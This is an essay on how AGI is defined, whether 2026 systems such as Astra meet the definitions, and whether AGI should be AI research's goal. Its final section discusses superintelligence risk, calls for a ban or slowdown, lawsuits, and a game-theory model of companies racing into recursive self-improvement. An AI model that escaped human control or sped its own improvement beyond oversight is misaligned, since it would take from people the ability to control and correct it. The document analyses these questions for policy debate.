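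Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and says it does only things he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. Taken literally, his first remark is a large concession, because a machine that can do whatever an experienced AI researcher can do is well above the median adult. Most adults would also fail a test of creativity that required original research.

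His argument about continued learning is stronger. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can learn from it and do better on Tuesday, but a model's training normally stops before people use it. Its developers can let it keep notes, but these help only if the model records the right things and finds them again. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories.

David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, answers that a person with a memory disorder can still be generally intelligent. Henry Molaison, for example, could form almost no new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but still scored above average on intelligence tests. He also needed care for the rest of his life and could not have trained for a new profession. His case supports Chen and colleagues if general intelligence means being able to reason about many subjects, but counts against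 them if general intelligence means being able to learn any job, as Nilsson and the 2009 roadmap required.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus doubts the depth of AI systems' abilities, especially their reliability. According to il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è* (2026), he thinks AGI requires flexible intelligence that is about as reliable as a person's and does not break down when a problem changes trivially. In December 2024 he turned such doubts into a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks at three levels of difficulty.

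| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| Best in the world | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-level discovery; convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

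If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but engineers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

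An ordinary adult might manage the first four tasks. Someone who was also a lawyer and a programmer might manage six, but to win the bet they would also have to do two of the things that only the most gifted people can do. Probably nobody alive could do eight. Chen and colleagues think this kind of test is unfair, and they would be right if Marcus meant eight out of ten as a minimum for AGI. But he and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so a machine that manages five might still be general.

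On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. At least two already looked within reach. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are relevant to the video-game task, although those games are small. Astra also converted a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into a form that a computer could check. For the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage require success on 20 papers out of 20. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of meeting that requirement (0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36).

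Such a demand for consistency is reasonable for software that handles people's money, but human experts make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues point to people's cognitive biases and to the false memories they often assert with confidence. A reader of Daily Nous answered this well by noting that a philosophy professor usually knows which parts of a subject she is unsure about, so her students can guess where her mistakes will be. If a language model makes as many mistakes as she does but gives no warning of them, its users have to check everything. Examiners could measure this difference by asking people and machines to rate their confidence in each answer and comparing the ratings with how often the answers are right.

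### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, whose field Goertzel and his associates had founded, responded to Brockman and Huang with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compares the public evidence about Astra with each of the tests it selects from more than seventy years of researchers' proposals. Many come from a survey presented at the 2020 AGI conference. They include Turing's game, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Robot Student test. The paper also covers newer benchmarks, the Marcus–Brundage tasks, and tests for robots and self-driving cars.

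Besides its two ARC-AGI-3 scores, Astra had direct results on some of the other newer benchmarks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The percentages don't share a common scale, but together the tests cover reasoning, browsing, software, science and professional work.

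Nobody had tested Astra directly on other proposed parts of general intelligence. For Turing's game and the Lovelace test, the society could offer evidence only from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design, and it may now be too easy. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how language models' abilities emerge, so even a bad poem by a modern model might be something its designers cannot explain.

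Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The society's most useful point is that the proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build but doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

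Defenders of the AGI claim should accept this point, because their own argument depends on comparing one machine with one person. They fairly object when critics compare one machine with the combined abilities of humanity. It would be just as unfair to combine GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, Astra's games and an unreleased model's mathematics, and then compare the result with one person. A newer model can often do what an older one could, so old results are some evidence of what it can do, but a developer may train it never to pretend to be human, which the Turing test requires.

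The proofs of 2026 are better evidence of AI's level of performance than of its breadth. Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations exceeds Chen and colleagues' standard for an expert, and arguably reaches their superhuman level in one subject. But a model can solve a famous open problem and still do badly at simple games, as GPT-5.6 did. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check each step.

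### Verdicts by definition

The table applies the definitions to the best systems of late 2026. "Not shown" means that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Definition of AGI | Reached? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: a very wide range of tasks, at any level | Yes, by 2023 | None |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth, with real depth in many fields | Yes, if physical skills and lasting memory are optional | A limit on how many gaps are acceptable |
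| Morris and colleagues: levels of general performance | Emerging AGI, yes; Competent AGI, not shown | An agreed list of tasks and a pass mark |
| Chollet: no tasks left that are easy for people but hard for AI | Not shown | A long search that finds no such tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten mental abilities | Not shown; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Scores for newer models, especially for memory |
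| Bennett: adapts as generally as a human scientist | Not shown | Tests of how much data and energy new research takes |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Not shown | Results across most paid work, with little supervision |
| Nilsson and the 2009 roadmap: people can teach it any job | No | One system that can learn both office and manual jobs |

Legg and Hutter's measure is missing because it has no threshold. The remaining definitions differ mainly in what they require, so someone who accepts Chen and colleagues' definition and someone who prefers Nilsson's could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has been reached. According to Information Age, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

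### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often accuse critics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that the industry has been extending the definition for years. Forrester prefers to keep the definition it published thirteen months before Astra, and thinks Astra meets it. Agüera y Arcas similarly complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence.

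Some changes to the standard were justified. In 1979 the writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess, so researchers had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

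Marcus's record is more mixed. After Elon Musk suggested that AGI might arrive by 2029, Marcus (2022) offered to bet $100,000 against it. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed five tasks, and a machine had to do at least three to count as AGI. Four of the five reappear in the bet with Brundage, which omits cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A machine that could follow films, understand novels and convert proofs would have met the 2022 standard but had only three of the eight successes required in 2024.

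Marcus's later list openly combines a test of AGI with a test of matching the most gifted people, and Brundage agreed to it. Still, anyone who cites failure on that list as proof that AGI hasn't arrived is using a higher standard than Marcus did in 2022. The 2022 standard would be fairer, though it would still require a machine to do three tasks reliably.

Critics help when they say in advance what a result will mean, as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3. It was therefore not changing its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI. Critics should also name the ability they think a successful machine still lacks. People can test a claim like "It can't remember what I taught it yesterday," engineers can work on it, and a future model could refute it, none of which is true of "It isn't really intelligent."

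AI companies have moved the standard too, usually to make it easier. According to Scientific American, Minsky predicted in 1970 a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Critics who still require physical tasks such as greasing a car are keeping to that standard, while companies that count only work done at a computer have lowered it. OpenAI's charter describes something that researchers could measure. But if AGI is a "spiritual concept", as Brockman put it, no test could show that OpenAI hasn't reached it.

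## Whether AGI should be the goal of the field

Engineers can't aim at a "spiritual concept", and even a precise definition of AGI wouldn't settle whether anyone should build it. Some researchers think pursuing AGI distracts the field from better goals. Others think the goal mainly benefits the companies that announce it. A growing number of people fear that those companies will succeed in building AGI.

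### The case for one large goal

Supporters of AGI argue that a shared goal gives specialists in vision, speech and planning a reason to combine their work. Like McCarthy and Nilsson, they also see pursuing AGI as a return to the field's original question.

They also argue that AGI could bring large benefits. OpenAI wrote in its 2015 founding announcement, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, that it was "hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society", and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. A machine that could do any kind of medical research, unlike a program that only reads X-rays, might help with diseases too rare to justify a program of their own. Suppose a specialised research program costs $10 million per disease, while a general one costs $5 billion to build and $1 million to apply to each disease. The specialised programs are cheaper for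 up to 555 diseases. For 7,000 diseases, they would cost $70 billion and the general system would cost $12 billion.

Recent history gives supporters some evidence. Companies that aimed at general ability built language models that overtook many specialised programs for translating, summarising and answering questions. But it is hard to know how much the goal contributed. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation. OpenAI, which had a broader goal, then made transformers much larger and trained them on a much wider range of text.

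### Six traps

The most detailed case against the goal is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), by sixteen researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits. They describe six "traps" that prevent researchers from choosing good goals. They accept that all six exist elsewhere in AI, but argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

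Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the first problem the *illusion of consensus*. A journalist who writes that a company is two years from AGI gives readers the impression that researchers agree on what the company is building. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to disagreement only when it is hidden. Computer scientists who study fairness know that its mathematical definitions conflict, so they can say which one they mean and argue about whether it is the right one. People don't have that argument about AGI when they use the term as though everyone understood it.

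A vague goal also leads to *supercharged bad science*, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". They also complain that researchers explore without a definite hypothesis and then present what they find as though they had set out to test it. If a researcher runs twenty tests, each with a 5% chance of a misleading success, the chance of at least one is 64%. A researcher who had to name the crucial test beforehand could not simply pick whichever one succeeded.

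Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a choice about what matters as a technical question, as with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare "intelligence" with "health" because both words imply a judgement about which abilities or conditions are desirable, and no formula can make that judgement for people.

In a *goal lottery*, a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives instead of merit. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks while companies invested heavily in expert systems, and the revival of neural networks in the 2010s owed much to chips that happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work is another example. They also fear that the ARC tests have become another leaderboard.

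*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts now. Researchers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for. For example, a company might sell the same assistant to a hospital, a bank and a school without deciding which mistakes would be unacceptable in each, leaving nurses, clerks and teachers to find out. "General" can mean at least eight things in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data and coping with situations that did not appear in training.

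The last trap is *normalised exclusion*. AGI would affect almost everybody, but few people have any say in what it should be. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, reportedly agreed in private to define it by $100 billion in profits. Even leading universities have only a fraction of large companies' computing power, and psychologists who study intelligence have little influence on the engineers who say they are building it.

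The first and fifth traps describe events since 2023 well, but the goal lottery is an awkward argument for opponents of AGI because, by the same reasoning, specialisation won the lottery in the 1980s and 1990s, when journals and funders rewarded narrow results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of each trap but don't measure how much of the damage comes from the goal of AGI. Bad benchmarks would surely survive if everybody stopped using the term.

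They recommend three changes. Researchers should state their goals much more specifically, so that "improve medicine with AGI" might become "miss fewer fractures in X-rays taken at night, with no more false alarms". The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and spread computing power more evenly among them. More people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label training data.

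Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that defining AGI better, instead of dropping it, would still leave one goal dominating a field that needs many, and would not remove the hopes and fears that people attach to the word. Anyone who wants money or power can describe AGI as a coming paradise or disaster, whatever definition researchers prefer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do admit that Morris and colleagues' levels avoid some of the traps, and that they can't rule out further improvements.

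If the field must have a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. This is vaguer than any definition of AGI, so it falls short of their own first recommendation. OpenAI also already says it wants to benefit all of humanity. Their better answer is that people have established ways of checking whether a technology meets its users' needs, and that the public could decide democratically what counts as a benefit. Their case for variety also doesn't require everyone to stop working on AGI, since a field with many goals could include it. The practical dispute is over how much of the money and computing power AGI should get.

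### Ideology and interests

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes a paper in which she and the philosopher Émile Torres ask how AGI became a dominant goal. They argue that the ideals behind this goal descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres think that the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people persist among those who want AGI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps those people avoid accountability.

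Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that they mistake shared assumptions for a shared ideology. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but nobody would predict a politician's policies from that. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Both believe AI will shape the future, but they disagree about almost everything that follows from that belief. Brennan thinks the real dispute with Torres is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

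An idea's history also doesn't determine whether it is good. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which scientists still use because they work. Gebru and Torres could answer that the old attitudes still do harm, but narrow systems can do the same kind of harm. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that only guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

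Gebru and Torres's stronger objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's ideology, is that engineers can't test AGI as they test other products. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and they can't do that for a machine that is supposed to work in any environment. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures for each.

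A defender of AGI could say that people are general too, and that societies license them one activity at a time. A driving test doesn't show whether the driver can perform surgery, and regulators could likewise test a general machine separately for each job. This is a good reply, but it works less well for machines whose abilities are uneven. Human abilities tend to go together, so an examiner who watches someone drive well for forty minutes can assume that the driver would recognise a child in the road. Examiners don't yet know which assumptions of this kind are safe for a machine.

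In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is itself a marketing term, and that promises of superhuman machines and warnings about them both inflate the importance of the companies involved. The AI Now Institute makes much the same point about "boosters" and people who warn of extinction. The news agency AFP reported in March 2025 that many researchers saw company leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin.

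But the companies' models have since proved theorems, which marketing could not have faked. There is also reason to doubt that warnings about AGI are advertising. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) doubted that a company benefits from the story that its product will end humanity. The panel was more worried that people who hear that AGI is inevitable may not try to influence it.

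### Does reaching AGI matter?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that AGI is not a useful milestone. In essays published in 2025, they argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on how quickly people adopt it. Everyone who saw the first atomic bomb explode in 1945 knew that it had worked, and the consequences followed within weeks. On the day a company builds AGI, by contrast, hospitals will still work under the same procedures and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an announcement of AGI would not help a business or a government decide what to do.

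This fits the autumn of 2026 fairly well, since OpenAI announced an "AGI era" and most people kept working as usual. It applies less well to AI companies' own research. A company that builds a machine able to do AI research can use it immediately, without waiting for hospitals or lawmakers to adapt. If that machine speeds up the development of the next one, the consequences could come quickly. So the important milestone, if there is one, would be the automation of AI research, which a system could reach without being able to do most other jobs.

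The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AGI is the wrong goal. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, he distinguishes machines that imitate workers, and so replace them, from machines that let workers do new things. He imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had built robots to do all the work of the time, such as herding sheep and making pots. The Greeks would have had leisure but no vaccines or jet engines, because most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing things that nobody could do before. He adds that workers keep their bargaining power when their abilities complement a machine.

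Brynjolfsson's Greek robots could only do existing jobs. If they could also have done an inventor's work, they might have developed the vaccines themselves, so the example is a stronger argument against building machines to imitate particular tasks than against general intelligence. It is also hard to build a machine that helps workers but can't replace them. A program that drafts contracts helps a lawyer take on more clients, but her firm may use it to employ fewer lawyers. Taxes and employers influence that choice at least as much as engineers do. None of this answers his point about bargaining power, which becomes more serious if machines can invent things too.

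### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants the field to keep an ambitious goal but drop generality from it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computers easily beat him. The paper concludes that he is bad at chess and merely better than other people, whose brains evolved to do other things.

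When LeCun made this argument in public in December 2025, Demis Hassabis replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. On their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real person has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis means what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun means what it can learn with the resources it has. Most people who define AGI by human breadth use "general" in neither sense. Chollet had already described human intelligence as general only in a limited sense, an idea that Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss as a contradiction in terms.

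They also appeal to the *no free lunch* theorem, which says that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. For example, a method might have to predict the third digit of a string of three zeros and ones from the first two. Across the eight possible strings, each opening pair is followed once by a 0 and once by a 1, so any rule is right exactly four times out of eight. To do better, a method has to assume that some strings are more likely than others, and it will do worse if that assumption is wrong.

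The theorem rules out a machine that is best at everything imaginable, but not one that is good at everything people care about, because the real world is far more regular than a list of all possible strings. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a system with limited resources will do better at one task if it doesn't have to learn others. They doubt that a machine built to fold both proteins and laundry would match AlphaFold at proteins, unless it contained a specialist for each. But a general system could contain specialists, or call on them as Nilsson's general program would have done, and its owner would still have one machine for both jobs.

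Their proposed goal is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This resembles Chollet's definition, except that they see no reason to compare machines with people once machines are ahead. They recommend systems that learn from unlabelled data and build an internal model of how the world works, and they want researchers to try a variety of designs instead of concentrating on language models.

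One reason is that language models write a word or part of a word at a time, so mistakes can accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model can never recover, the chance of a flawless result is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, after 100 steps, and 0.004% after 1,000. In practice, models often notice and repair their mistakes. In November 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) listed working coherently over long periods among the abilities of the leading systems.

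Goldfeder and colleagues say a good goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject OpenAI's definition as unmeasurable because the list of valuable tasks never stops growing. Their own goal covers any task with "utility", a term they leave undefined, so anyone testing for it would face the same endless list. Their goal is also harder to reach than most versions of AGI, since the system must be able to beat people at everything they do. Their emphasis on learning improves on a checklist of skills, but Chollet, Wang and Nilsson had already called for it.

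### What researchers themselves want

The AAAI panel also surveyed 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. When asked to choose, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that some 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, 70% opposed a pause in research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% wanted any AGI that a private company developed to be under public control.

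The 77% are not all opponents of AGI. Somebody who wants AGI, but only if it is safe, could reasonably have chosen the first option. In the survey's section on reasoning, which slightly over half the respondents answered, 47% called a focus on human-level reasoning essential and another 41.6% called it valuable. The figures for reasoning in particular fields were similar, at 42.8% and 49.6%. Most researchers evidently want both kinds of reasoning and don't see them as rivals, although many critics and supporters of AGI do.

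A larger survey found similar results. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. Among respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and four in ten did not. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

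Thinking AGI is inevitable is different from wanting it, although people who thought it inevitable were also more supportive of fast development. When researchers were asked to name their single greatest worry, 3% named existential risk and 5% named hype, compared with 10% naming hype among those who doubted that AGI was inevitable.

Both surveys are now old, and the respondents had not seen the proofs and game results of 2026. The 76% may have been right about scaling alone, since companies have changed their training methods as well as enlarging their models, but researchers today would probably be less sceptical about AGI. They may not give it a higher priority, however. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the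 most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ too much for a direct comparison with the 70% who opposed a pause in the AAAI survey, but the results don't suggest growing enthusiasm.

The companies' aims are much clearer. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose stated goal is to build AGI. Less than a quarter of the AAAI respondents put that goal first, so the field has not adopted it if every researcher counts equally, though it could be said to have done so if research is weighted by spending. The AAAI panel notes that more and more researchers work in companies because the necessary hardware is there. Those who join one of these three laboratories work towards its goal, whatever their own views. The change of goal therefore seems to have happened mainly in a few rich companies, and to have spread more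 through jobs and computing power than through persuasion.

### Too dangerous to build?

Critics such as Bender and Hanna think companies exaggerate what they can build. Others want the goal abandoned because they fear companies could succeed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Steve Wozniak, whose doubts about robots inspired the coffee test. Stuart Russell also signed, although his research aims to make very capable machines safe by leaving them uncertain about what people want.

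The statement leaves room for specialised AI and perhaps for AGI, since it concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. A law would need a more exact limit, which regulators could recognise before a company crossed it. They would also have to decide whether the limit applied to groups of systems. If it applied only to single systems, a company could legally run a million copies of a human-level one, which together might be as hard to control as one system above the limit.

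Campaigners have also gone to court. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. Given those warnings, it would be hard for the companies to argue in court that the danger is imaginary. Even if the nonprofits win, though, the court can't order laboratories in China to stop.

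Voters are broadly sympathetic to restrictions on AI. In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In another study, described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

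Developers have mostly replied that stopping is impractical, without dismissing the fear. In their 2023 statement on superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Anthropic has long maintained that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful companies leading its development. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at Davos in 2026 but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

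Each company can make this argument truthfully while adding to the problem, because its own work is part of what its rivals call inevitable. Conitzer uses game theory to study whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. A simple example shows why the level of danger matters. Suppose two companies each decide whether to go ahead, and each attempt has a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, a company that goes ahead alone gets 10 and its rival gets 2. If both go ahead safely, each gets 6, and if both wait, each gets 7. The table shows one company's average result at this level of risk and when each attempt has a 40% chance of disaster.

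| Risk per attempt | The company's choice | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Wait | 7 | 1.6 |
| 20% | Go ahead | 8 | 3.84 |
| 40% | Wait | 7 | 1.2 |
| 40% | Go ahead | 6 | 2.16 |

If the risk is 20%, each company does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 3.84, though both would get 7 by waiting. Only a rule with penalties would stop them. If the risk is 40%, a company does better to wait as long as it is sure its rival is waiting too, so inspectors who could reassure both sides might be enough. Companies therefore have good reason to want inspections if they believe the risk is high, but good reason to cheat if they believe it is low.

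In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, because no company or country wants to do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

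By September, several company heads were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called this a "Cold War tactic". President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

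Training the most advanced models currently takes enormous data centres that are difficult to hide, which would help inspectors. That makes OpenAI's comparison with global surveillance look exaggerated for now. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 410 in five years. An agreement based on counting chips would have to lower its limit every year and eventually cover computers owned by thousands of ordinary businesses.
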